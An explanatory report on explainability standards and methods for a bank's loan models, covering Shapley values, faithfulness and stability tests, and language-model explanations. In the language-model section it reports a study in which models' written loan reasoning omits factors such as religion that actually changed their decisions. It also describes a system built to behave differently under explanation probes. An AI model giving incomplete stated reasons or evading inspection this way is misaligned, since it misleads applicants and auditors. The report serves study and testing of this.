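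These outputs are much more useful if they are kept together. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) finds that research on explainable AI largely lacks a life-cycle view. People gather explanatory information to answer one question and store it separately, so someone has to compute it again when a similar question comes up. The paper proposes a single auditable record for each opaque model, which grows as people observe the model's behaviour. This would suit the bank, whose evaluators, complaints staff and auditors will all eventually ask about postcodes. It would save some work but also add some, because the record itself would need documentation.

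TS 6254 devotes little space to the later stages. Operation and monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation all start on page 14 and retirement on page 15, while the evaluation of the component runs to about two pages. An applicant can contest a refusal only once the system is in operation, so the applicant's needs matter most in the stages with the least guidance. Page counts are a crude measure, though, and much of the guidance for earlier stages probably applies to them too.

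### What ISO/IEC 5338 and the German specification add

To the guidance in TS 6254, ISO/IEC 5338 adds actual requirements, many of which it takes over from two general standards on systems and software engineering. It adapts their processes to AI and adds three of its own, for acquiring knowledge, for preparing data and for continuous validation. The parts that affect explanations vary in strength:

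| Point in the life cycle | What ISO/IEC 5338 calls for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Justify and document any process, activity or task left out as irrelevant | Requirement |
| Stakeholder needs | Obtain explicit agreement on stakeholder requirements | Requirement, taken from the general standards |
| System requirements | Consider requirements on transparency and explainability | Recommendation |
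| Choice of algorithm | Take into account how interpretable the model can be | One aspect of a required activity |
| Risk management | Keep an audit trail of data sources, risk analysis and decisions | Requirement for safety-related systems, recommendation for others |
| Continuous validation | Monitor requirements likely to change, such as transparency and fairness | Requirement |
| Disposal | Extend disposal to data as well as the system | Recommendation |

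A bank can therefore conform to ISO/IEC 5338 without explaining anything to applicants, provided it has considered whether to do so. If it sets a requirement for explanations and expects the need for them to change over time, it also has to monitor that requirement, and an auditor can check that it does.

The wording on audits is less clear. An audit trail is compulsory only for safety-related systems, and a credit model would not usually be one. But the same paragraph states that development of an AI system "shall include an audit strategy", without limiting this to safety-related systems. On a strict reading, the bank needs at least an audit strategy. The example in the text is to store past decisions with a reference to the model that made them and a record of how the team created that model.

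DIN SPEC 92001-3, a free 24-page specification from the German standards institute DIN, covers similar topics. Its scope describes it as a guide to promoting explainability throughout a model's life cycle and states that it contains no implementation requirements (DIN, 2023). Its abstract says it specifies criteria to promote explainability (Olschewski, Bluhm et al., 2023), but without implementation requirements those criteria cannot be binding. The specification cites TS 6254, which ISO/IEC did not publish until two years later.

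The main advantage of DIN (2023) is that it combines people and stages. Its contents list includes a single table with stakeholder roles as columns and life cycle stages as rows. TS 6254 covers stakeholders and the life cycle in separate clauses, so a reader has to work out which roles matter at deployment. DIN (2023) also groups information needs under four activities, namely developing, providing, using and evaluating a system. A bank could copy the table's layout and write in each cell what it will supply. An empty cell would mean either that nobody needs an explanation there or that the bank has forgotten someone.

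The German document also has headings on technical illiteracy, intentional obfuscation and system complexity as sources of opacity. The last two roughly match the closed and opaque boxes of TS 6254, but technical illiteracy depends on the reader. A scorecard may be clear to the loan officer but opaque to an applicant who has never seen one. A plainer letter or a phone call might help that applicant more than improving the model, which would not help at all.

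The DIN document also includes a section on when an explanation is needed, with headings on reliability and stakes. TS 6254 has no such heading. A loan refusal can affect someone's life for years, so there is a strong case for explaining it. A bank that also uses AI to predict how much paper its branches will need could probably leave those predictions unexplained unless they were often wrong. The DIN document's "Explainability by Design" process has three steps, for analysing requirements, designing the explanation technically and validating it, but none for the years in which people use the system.

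### Who decides whose need comes first

None of these documents makes anyone responsible for settling conflicts between stakeholders. The roles in TS 6254 describe what people and organisations do in a supply chain, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that the types are "neither unique, comprehensive, nor non-overlapping". Under EU law, however, providers and deployers have legal duties. The transparency standards ISO/IEC 12792 and IEEE 7001 have their own stakeholder groups, so a firm that uses several documents may have to reconcile several lists.

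If the bank builds its own model, it is the developer, the service provider and the AI user, and its testing team may also be the evaluator. The developers want technical detail, the compliance department wants a letter it can defend in court, and the loan officers want an answer in under a second. All of them can appeal to the bank's board of directors, but the applicant and the credit bureau can't. A fuller letter would help the applicant find the wrongly recorded missed payment, but it would probably also lead to more complaints, which cost the bank money. Unless a rule requires the fuller letter or someone is responsible for providing it, the bank is likely to send the short one.

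Outsourcing creates a different problem because it divides the roles among several organisations. Suppose a vendor builds and hosts the model, an integrator connects it to the bank's forms, and the credit bureau supplies the payment history. When the applicant disputes the missed payment, the bureau has the record, the integrator knows how the form passed it on, and the vendor knows how many points it took off the score. The bank owes the applicant an answer but has only the score. ISO/IEC 5338 allows for separate organisations owning different stages, and it lists AI-specific matters for suppliers and customers to negotiate, such as datasets, monitoring and correcting poor performance. Explanations are not on the list, so a contract that followed it could leave the bank with no right to one.

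ISO/IEC 5338 comes closest to a solution with its decision management process, a structured way to compare alternatives at any point in the life cycle and choose the most beneficial one. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition stresses that AI makes it even more important to define the decision-making process in advance. But its AI-specific examples concern matters such as retiring a system or updating a contract, and it does not specify who should judge what is most beneficial, or for whom. DIN has also planned a specification on transparency that would cover which actors are responsible for providing information. That would help to show who is responsible for answering the applicant, but not whose needs come first when two people want different answers.

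A standards committee has good reasons not to rank stakeholders itself. During an emergency, a doctor's need for a quick explanation may outweigh an auditor's need for a complete one, but a month later the auditor's need may matter more. People's legal rights also differ between countries. But a committee could require each organisation to name someone to decide the ranking and to record the reasons. ISO/IEC 5338 already requires reasons for leaving out a process, so a similar rule for leaving out an audience would be a small extension.

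Until then the bank has to make its own rule. It could put a manager from outside the development team in charge of explanations, with the power to delay a launch. It could also require that a simplified letter never contradict the technical record. It would also need contracts that oblige the vendor, the integrator and the bureau to supply their parts of an explanation within a fixed time. The bank can impose such terms on a small vendor fairly easily, but a large credit bureau with many other customers may refuse.

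## Which explanation methods do the standards list, and do they cover large language models?

TS 6254 sorts explanation methods into four families, and none of the headings in its contents list mentions large language models or agents. Clause 8 covers what a reader needs and what a method requires, clause 9 describes the methods, and Annex B illustrates their properties over ten pages. ISO/IEC sells the text of all three and only the headings are free, so the examples below rely on the ordinary meaning of the headings. The introduction, available in the free preview of Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), describes the taxonomy and the list of approaches as non-exhaustive, so a bank can follow TS 6254 and still use a method it does not list.

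### Describing the need first

Clause 8 has headings for seven properties of an explanation need. For the refused loan applicant and the auditor, a bank might fill them in like this:

| Heading in clause 8 | Refused applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise profile of the audience | Knows nothing about credit models | Tests them for a living |
| Frame activity | Deciding whether to contest or reapply | Checking a year's lending against the bank's rules |
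| Scope of information | One refusal | All decisions |
| Completeness | Every deduction from the score | Every feature that can affect a score |
| Depth | Which debts the bank counted | How the bank chose and trained the model |
| Reasoning path | From the refusal back to what would have changed it | From the application forward to the score |
| Implicit and explicit explanations | A letter that states the reasons | Records from which the auditor can work out the reasons |

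Completeness and depth are easy to confuse. A letter that lists both deductions but doesn't show which loans went into the debt figure is complete but shallow. A letter that traces the missed payment to a particular credit bureau record but omits the debts is deep but incomplete. An applicant with an error in the payment record needs both, because they have to know that the missed payment counted and where the bank got that information.

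The clause then lists six forms of explanation. The bank could present the applicant's two deductions as numbers, a bar chart (visual), a sentence in a letter (textual) or a table of rules and points (structured). An example-based explanation might describe a successful applicant with the same payment record but lower debts. With an interactive tool, the applicant could enter a lower debt figure and see the new score. The last two forms carry some risk for the bank, because an example can expose another customer's details, and anyone who can query the model often enough can start to copy it. The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft includes a heading for security and privacy in its annex on concerns and limitations.

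Finally, the technical constraints cover genericity, transparency requirements and display requirements. A bank can check whether the method works on its type of model, whether it needs access to the model's internal values, and whether the reader has a suitable screen. For example, the bank can't use gradient-based methods if a vendor hosts the model and returns only scores, and it can't show a heatmap to a customer who phones the branch.

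### One method from each family

Clause 9 has about nine pages on post hoc methods, more than on any other family, and about three on empirical analysis. The IEEE guide groups similar tools by when developers use them, while TS 6254 groups them by how they make a system understandable.

**Empirical analysis** studies a system's behaviour through experiments. One listed method is ablation, which means removing something and measuring the difference. Suppose the bank retrains its model without postcodes and accuracy falls from 84.0% to 83.9%. The bank now knows it can do without postcodes, but not whether the original model relied on them, because income and address history may carry much of the same information and the retrained model may have switched to those. The experiment also doesn't explain to an applicant why the original model refused them.

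**Post hoc methods** analyse a finished model. In the freely available text, ISO/IEC names only two, the contrastive explanations method and a variant of it, both in the list of abbreviations. However, the definitions include "feature-based explanation", and give as an example a measure of how much each input feature contributes to the output for one case. Shapley values, which many lenders' tools report, are such a measure.

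**Inherently interpretable components** are parts of a system that people can read, such as the bank's scorecard. Elia and colleagues give a less obvious example, a neural network with a prototype layer, which classifies each input by comparing it with representative examples. The loan officer might see that an application resembled those of three past borrowers, two of whom had defaulted. This comparison is part of the model's own calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. But the officer cannot read the rest of the network, which determines what counts as a resemblance.

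**Architecture- and task-driven methods** change the design of the system or its task. In multi-step processing, for example, the bank could use one model to estimate disposable income from bank statements and a second to turn that estimate into a risk score. If the first model counted a tax refund as salary, the loan officer could notice and correct the figure without understanding either model.

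Clause 9 ends with a separate heading for data explanation, outside the four families.

### A Shapley value worked by hand

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a loan, the players are the applicant's features and the payoff is the model's prediction. SHAP is the best-known software for estimating it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the formula for feature $i$ out of $d$ features:

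$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $[d]$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any set of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a reference or background group of other people. The fraction in front weights each set so that the result is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

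With two features, debt and income, there are only two orders. Suppose the model predicts a 0.60 risk of default for the applicant. The table shows its average predictions when it has less information, using two reference groups. The figures are invented.

| | All past applicants | Approved borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Debt known | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Income known | 0.35 | 0.40 |
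| Both known | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Shapley value of debt** | **0.20** | **0.15** |
| **Shapley value of income** | **0.10** | **0.35** |

The first calculation uses all past applicants. If debt is considered first, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.45, an increase of 0.15. If it is considered after income, it raises the risk from 0.35 to 0.60, an increase of 0.25. The average increase from debt is 0.20. Income adds 0.05 if it is considered first and 0.15 if it is considered second, so its average is 0.10. The two averages add up to the full difference between 0.30 and 0.60.

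When the comparison is with approved borrowers, debt adds 0.10 or 0.20, for an average of 0.15, and income adds 0.30 or 0.40, for an average of 0.35. This reverses the order, so income now ranks above debt. It would happen if approved borrowers had much higher incomes than past applicants in general but slightly larger debts.

Both columns have the same model, applicant and prediction, and the arithmetic is correct in both. Yet a refusal letter based on one column would give debt as the main reason, while a letter based on the other would give income. The applicant might respond to the first letter by spending a year paying off loans, and to the second by looking for a better-paid job.

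### Does any document fix the reference group?

The free parts of the standards give no guidance on choosing a reference group, background or baseline. None of these is among the thirty terms that TS 6254 defines, and no heading in its contents list covers them. The free descriptions of the IEEE guide do not mention them either. The paid pages on local post hoc methods may discuss the choice, but TS 6254 is mostly guidance, so a recommendation there would still leave the decision to the bank.

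The problem was already known when the drafters were working. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warned that the choice of feature distribution changes attributions "not just in quantity, but also in quality". A standard also has no obvious default to adopt, since *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to compare against a single reference case only when that case is informative.

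*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) offers the most useful rule, which is to choose the background group to fit the contrastive question the explanation should answer. If an applicant asks, "Why did I get refused when others got the loan?", the bank should compare the applicant with approved borrowers. If an auditor asks why the application looks riskier than usual, all past applicants are a better choice. A standard could require the bank to disclose which group it used, since no single group suits every purpose.

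Two more choices can change the answer:

- **How to fill the gaps.** The calculation above combines the applicant's known features with other people's values for the rest. A "conditional" version instead fills in values that tend to go with the known ones, such as typical debts for people on the applicant's income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that this version can credit a feature that the model does not use at all, if it is correlated with one that the model does use. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model without postcodes was relying on them.
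- **Which output to explain.** Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature can differ depending on whether the output is a probability, log-odds (a rescaled probability) or a yes-or-no decision.

The second choice matters even in the small example. Suppose the reference is one typical applicant with the figures in the first column, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.50. Only debt and income together push the risk above that threshold, so the four outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 1. Debt and income now each get half the credit for the refusal, whereas debt got twice as much credit as income for the risk score.

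SHAP explanations can also vary by chance, because the software usually works with a sample of the reference group. Hwang and colleagues explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background records each time. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, with a neural network designed for tables, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. Rankings were much more stable on a smaller German credit dataset, where the same feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Even on the German dataset, though, two runs explaining the same confident refusal shared none of their top three features. The first listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the second listed savings, checking account status and credit history. The software also makes other random choices, so Hwang and colleagues do not attribute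 all of the variation to the background sample.

Replacing the random sample with a small set of typical records made the runs agree much more closely, but on the large credit dataset the top three features then often differed from those computed with the full background data. The bank's explanations would be consistent, but they would compare applicants with the typical records instead of the full data. Rerunning the explanation is safer but slow. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant, and five runs take five times as long.

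The bank could require the supplier by contract to name the reference group, store the sample with each explanation and say which output the figures describe. If the order of two reasons changes between runs, the bank shouldn't call either one the main reason in the letter.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these choices by not using post hoc explanations for such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten and the loan officer can't tell which one, the officer has little reason to trust it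 for any of them.

This argument would be less persuasive if interpretable models made much worse decisions. Rudin disputed that they do, at least for structured data with meaningful features, where simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Rudin's suggested rule was narrower than the paper's title, as it would bar a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well.

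The problem with reference groups strengthens Rudin's case. A scorecard has a built-in reference, an applicant who loses no points, and it gives the same deductions every time. According to a commentary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss banking law site, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations (which describe what would have to change for a different result) have similar weaknesses. They can be unstable and inaccurate, and there is no ground truth to check them against.

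One reply is that complex models sometimes perform better. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, suggests that in such cases regulators may need to accept some trade-off between explainability and performance, provided that banks assess and manage the risks. For calculating the capital that banks must hold against losses, it raises the possibility of restricting complex models to certain types of exposure or setting a minimum for the results.

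This reply is consistent with Rudin's rule, which applies only when performance is equal. The remaining dispute is over how hard a bank must look for a good readable model and how small a performance gap counts as equal. A neural network that is half a percentage point more accurate would get 500 more decisions right in every 100,000 applications. The bank can know the size of the gap only if it builds a serious scorecard and compares it with the network.

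Another reply is that an explanation can be true without reproducing the whole model. The bank can check a claim about one case, such as "The model would have approved this application if the applicant's debts had been 35% of income", by running the model again. Rudin's argument is strongest against a simple model that stands in for a complex one across all applicants, and weaker against a narrow claim like this. However, the applicant may need more than one such claim to understand the refusal.

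TS 6254 has headings for both families, and its contents list shows no preference between them. Elia and colleagues treat interpretable models as the preferred practice "if possible for the use case at hand". An interpretable model is probably possible for the bank's loans, since the data are a table of familiar features. It is much harder to build one for a task such as answering customers' emails, where the input is free text and nobody knows how to write a scorecard that can produce the replies.

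### What the list offers for language models

The definitions in TS 6254 are broad enough to include language models. According to ISO/IEC, a "decision" can be a sentence or an image, so a chatbot's answer counts as one. But these definitions do not provide a method for explaining language models. The list of abbreviations includes convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly for images, but nothing specific to language models.

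Suppose the bank has a language model read each application in full and write a decision. To use Shapley values, the bank could treat every word as a feature, but a 300-word application has more than 10^90 possible combinations of known and unknown words, though software can sample some of them. The bank could instead divide the text into ten passages, which leaves 1,024 combinations. At two seconds per call, running them one after another would take 34 minutes for each applicant. The bank would also have to decide how to present an application with its income passage removed, because the gap itself may affect the model's decision.

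Another option, which takes far fewer resources, is to have the model write its reasons along with the decision. TS 6254 lists this under the heading "rationale generation as auxiliary output". However, a rationale in the TS 6254 sense has to identify what actually affected the decision, not just what would have justified it. A language model can easily write a good justification, but readers can't tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons affected the decision.

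In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this on loan applications. They gave seven language models from 2025 a set of 2,500 synthetic applications and had each model reason in writing before approving or rejecting. A separate language model suggested factors that might influence the decisions, such as religion or tone, and wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers then looked for factors that shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount but that the models seldom cited in their written reasoning as a basis for the decision (the cut-off was 30% of the responses in pairs where the decision changed).

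Every one of the seven models had at least one such factor:

| Factor | Models affected | Shift in approval rate | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Five of seven | 1.5 to 2.8 points | Women |
| English proficiency | Three | 2.1 to 4.8 points | Proficient speakers |
| Tone of the application | Two | 3.3 and 4.4 points | Formal writers |
| Ethnicity | Two | 2.0 to 6.0 points | Minority applicants |
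| Religion | One | 3.7 points | Minority religions |

The religion result shows that an incomplete explanation can be convincing. Two versions of a loan application had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either answer alone would find nothing wrong with it. Across all the pairs where religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses mentioned religion in their reasoning.

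The effects are fairly small, and about a third of the biases found across the study's three tasks (the other two were hiring and university admissions) have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The paired versions may also have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors. The method can also miss biases. It detected 85% of the secret biases that Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately gave a model, and it cannot find a factor that nobody suggests. The percentages may not hold for newer models, but the study shows that a bank cannot assume the stated reasons are complete.

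Training a model to reason at length did not seem to reduce unmentioned biases. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number on the loan task in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and in a related model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast cited demographic factors much more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant to the loan. This makes its reasoning more open, but its decisions may still be biased.

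Written reasoning still has some value. Arcuschin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Emmons and others arguing that, on sufficiently complex tasks, a model needs the written steps to reach its answer. Monitoring the steps is then more informative, although they need not contain everything the model used. A simple loan decision is probably not complex enough for this to apply. In the hiring task, the effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points Karvonen and Marks found on the same data in 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the written reasoning. So asking for reasons may make decisions somewhat fairer even when the reasons are incomplete.

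The test is a form of empirical analysis, one of the families of methods in TS 6254. It needs only the model's outputs, so a bank can run it on a model that a vendor hosts. It works well for an auditor studying many decisions but badly for explaining one applicant's result. The researchers ran each version of an application only once, and a language model can give different answers to the same text, so a single changed decision could be due to chance. To tell an applicant whether religion affected their refusal, the bank would have to run both versions many times.

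### Looking inside the model, and following an agent

Researchers can also trace a model's internal computation. They look for patterns that represent something, such as an applicant's gender, then alter those patterns and see whether the decision changes. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks confirmed that internal representations of demographic traits cause biases like those in the loan experiment. Such evidence is closer to a rationale in the TS 6254 sense than anything the model writes about itself, because it concerns what affected the decision.

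Tracing cannot yet provide the explanation a bank would need for a refusal letter. It can show that gender played a part, but not how gender combined with debt, income and everything else in the application, and researchers have to know which factor to look for. It also requires access to the model's internal values. The cdbf.ch commentary notes that banks most commonly use proprietary language models, so in practice only the vendor could do the tracing. TS 6254 has no heading for tracing, though it could fit under post hoc methods.

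Agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps using other software, are harder still. A loan agent might fetch the credit record, read the payslips, ask the applicant for more documents and then decide. The TS 6254 definition of behaviour includes "a relationship among multiple decisions", so it covers a series like this. The nearest heading is multi-step processing, but in the bank's two-step example a designer had fixed the steps in advance, whereas an agent can take different steps for each applicant. A log would show that the agent asked one applicant for extra payslips and not another, but it would not show why.

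Small biases can also add up. Suppose an agent runs four checks, and applicants from one group pass each check 90% of the time while those from another pass 87% of the time. Then 65.6% of the first group pass all four, compared with 57.3% of the second. The gap grows from three points to more than eight, and an explanation of the last check alone would miss most of it. The bank could replay whole runs with one detail changed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with single decisions. But each test would take longer, and runs that diverge at the first step are hard to compare.

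For now, the bank can avoid much of this by using the language model only to extract the applicant's income and debts from payslips and bank statements. The loan officer can check those figures against the documents. The bank could then use a scorecard to make the decision and list the scorecard's deductions in any refusal letter.

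## How can anyone test whether an explanation is good enough?

Engineers can test whether an explanation matches the model, whether it stays much the same when the input barely changes, and whether people can use it. The freely available text of the main standards documents sets no minimum score for any of these tests, so a bank that wants a pass mark for the explanations in its refusal letters has to choose both the test and the mark.

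### What the documents offer

TS 6254 has a subclause, 7.4.2, on evaluating the explainability component, but readers have to buy the text from ISO/IEC. The free overview says explanations can help to identify the causes of an incorrect decision, ensure that a decision was made for the right reasons, and strengthen confidence in the system, among other examples. A bank can test the first two against facts, for instance by planting an error in an application and seeing whether the explanation exposes it. Confidence is a poor target, because a persuasive letter from the bank would score well in a customer survey whether or not it was true. The drafters seem to have known this, since the annex on limitations in the March 2025 draft has headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and information overload.

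According to its abstract, IEEE 2894 provides "measurable solutions to evaluate AI systems in terms of explainability". IEEE's examples are availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, none of which measures an explanation. A scoring model could do well on all six and still produce misleading explanations.

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a list of qualities that buyers and developers can specify and measure. The contents list of the European edition, from ISO/IEC (2024), has two headings for transparency and none for explainability. In a draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC (2022) defined transparency as a "degree" and linked it to documentation, logs and ease of outside inspection, but the product model's clause on transparency gave no formula or threshold. TS 25058, the companion guidance from ISO/IEC (2024), also lists transparency under user satisfaction, next to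 trust, pleasure and comfort. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), mentions explainability in a note, as one part of reducing societal and ethical risks. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026, and CEN lists publication for July 2027.

The clearest obligations are in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), which is free to read and comes from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It contains requirements that an auditor can check. The documentation has to state the system's purpose, identify each data source and its role, and show who is liable for correcting errors. Designers also have to publish the accuracy they expect, preferably as precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases that it finds). In ETSI's example, a system processes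 a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats and labels eight animals as dogs, five of them correctly. Its precision is 5/8 and its recall is 5/12.

These figures describe the decisions rather than the explanations, though, so a bank could publish excellent figures and still send every refused applicant a false reason. Some of the other requirements are harder to check than they look. For example, the statement of purpose has to be unambiguous, which ETSI explains as impossible to interpret in more than one way, but no auditor could prove that.

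### NIST's four principles

The most useful list of what to test comes from NIST scientists. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that an explainable system should meet four principles:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle sets no standard of quality, so even "You did not meet our lending criteria" might qualify.
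- **Meaningful.** The intended recipients understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy. A bank can give a true or false reason for refusing someone, whether or not the refusal was correct. The letter citing high debts for a refusal based on postcode counts as an explanation under TS 6254, but it would fail on explanation accuracy.

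Phillips and colleagues set no target for any principle, partly because accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict. They give the example of a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The alert leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it would score as inaccurate on some metrics, but its brevity helps people act quickly.

They also found little work on testing knowledge limits and left the subject out of their review. A bank could still run a crude test by submitting 100 applications from companies to a model built for personal loans. The system should pass all 100 to a member of staff. Each application it scored instead would count as a failure, however well it explained the score.

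### Does the explanation match the model?

A deletion test measures faithfulness by removing whatever the explanation ranks as important and seeing how much the output changes. Phillips and colleagues describe versions for images, in which researchers gradually delete the most important pixels and record how far the classification score falls. For loans, the bank could do this:

1. Score an application and get an explanation that ranks its features.
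2. Replace the top-ranked feature with a reference value, such as the average for past applicants, and score the application again.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original values is left.
4. Repeat this for a large sample of applications, and compare the results with those for random rankings.

Suppose the model predicts a 0.60 risk of default for an applicant, and 0.30 for an application made up entirely of reference values. Tool A ranks the features as debts, missed payment, income and time at address. Tool B ranks them as income, time at address, missed payment and debts. With invented figures, the test might go like this:

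| Features replaced | Risk, in tool A's order | Risk, in tool B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Three | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Four | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Average after each replacement** | **0.36** | **0.46** |

A lower average is better here because it means the top-ranked features were the ones raising the risk. Random rankings would average about 0.41 in this example, so tool A does better than chance and tool B does worse.

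The result depends on the reference values, just as Shapley values do. In the earlier two-feature example, replacing debt with values from all past applicants cuts the risk from 0.60 to 0.35, while replacing income cuts it only to 0.45, so an explanation that ranks debt first would pass. With values from approved borrowers, replacing debt cuts the risk to 0.40 and replacing income cuts it to 0.20, so the same explanation would fail. A supplier who can choose the reference group can therefore influence the result, so the bank should fix the group before the test starts.

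Replacing features one at a time can also create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with an average income and enormous debts. The model may give odd results for them because its training data included no one similar. Phillips and colleagues describe a study by Hooker and others that removed the important pixels, retrained the system and then measured its accuracy. Retraining adapts the model to the missing pixels but, as with ablation, the result applies to a new model.

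A dishonest supplier could design a system to produce misleading explanations. Phillips and colleagues describe how Slack and others built a system that gave its usual answers on real data but behaved differently on the slightly altered inputs that a tool such as LIME uses. The tool then explained the harmless behaviour on the altered inputs and missed how the system behaved on real data. A deletion test also relies on altered inputs, so the same trick might work against it.

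An easy way to catch a useless explanation is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. According to Phillips and colleagues, Adebayo and others measured how much image explanations changed between differently trained models, and Sixt and others randomised the middle layers of a network. If a heatmap looks the same after engineers have scrambled much of what the network learned, it can't reveal much about that learning.

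For a global explanation, the bank can measure behavioural accuracy. Suppose the bank summarises its neural network as a short list of rules, and the rules agree with the network on 940 of 1,000 applications, a score of 94%. If 100 of the applicants have irregular incomes and account for 40 of the 60 disagreements, the score for that group is only 60%. The rules would meet an overall threshold of 90% but fall well below it in the cases where the loan officer most needs help.

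The most direct test is to run the explanation tool on a model whose reasons the bank already knows. On the old scorecard, the applicant lost points for debts and a missed payment. Suppose the tool lists debts, income and postcode. On two measures borrowed from ETSI, its precision is 1/3, because one of its three reasons is right, and its recall is 1/2, because it found one of the two real reasons. A tool that fails on a simple scorecard isn't worth trying on a neural network, although one that passes may still fail on the network.

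### Does it survive a small change?

If an applicant's income were 0.5% higher, the bank would expect nearly the same explanation. To test this, it can alter an application slightly many times, get a new explanation each time and measure how much the explanation changes. Phillips and colleagues report that Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola did this by adding random noise to the inputs.

Suppose the predicted risk stays at 0.60 after the small rise in income. These invented figures show how much of the risk two tools attribute to each feature. Both tools started with the figures in the second column.

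| Feature | Before | Tool C after | Tool D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Missed payment | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Income | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Time at address | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Total movement** | | **0.02** | **0.30** |

Tool D's explanation changed by as much as the whole amount it was supposed to explain. Before attributing this to the change in income, the bank should rerun both tools on the original application, because SHAP's random sampling can change the leading reasons even when the input stays the same.

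An unstable explanation can still be correct. The scorecard takes off 60 points when debts exceed 40% of income, so an applicant at 40.1% gets a deduction that an applicant at 39.9% does not. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly at that point because the score does. The bank may decide that this sharp cut-off is unfair, but it would have to change the model to remove it.

A stable explanation can also be worthless. If the bank sent every refused applicant the same letter, its explanations would get a perfect stability score. So it makes sense to measure stability together with faithfulness, as Elia and colleagues do with a combined "fidelity-robustness score" for LIME and SHAP. The bank should still ask for the two scores separately, since high stability could hide low faithfulness in a combined score.

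### Can people use it?

Neither of these tests involves a reader, but Phillips and colleagues describe two that measure whether people have understood a model. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, and predict what the system would do if the input changed in a particular way. Researchers then compare how accurately people predict when given different explanations.

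Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a refused applicant needs. The bank could send volunteers a sample refusal letter and ask which of four changes would have led to approval, then run the model to find the right answer. A second group would answer the same question using the bank's old letter.

Suppose there are 50 people in each group, and 37 (74%) get it right with the new letter compared with 31 (62%) with the old one. The margin of error on that 12-point difference is about 18 percentage points, so the new letter may be no better. The bank would need nearly 500 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference.

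*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that explain their own behaviour, found that many researchers preferred scores that a computer can calculate, because studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to organise. Participants in such studies typically do a task twice, once with explanations and once without. Half of them should start with the explanations, or the researchers may mistake improvement from practice for better understanding.

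More information doesn't always help. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people could better predict a model's house price estimates when the model was less transparent, perhaps because the more transparent model gave them too much to take in. In a study by Anderson and others, however, people with no training in AI understood a system's actions best when they saw two kinds of explanation together. The bank can't tell from a letter's length whether it will work, so it has to test the letter on people.

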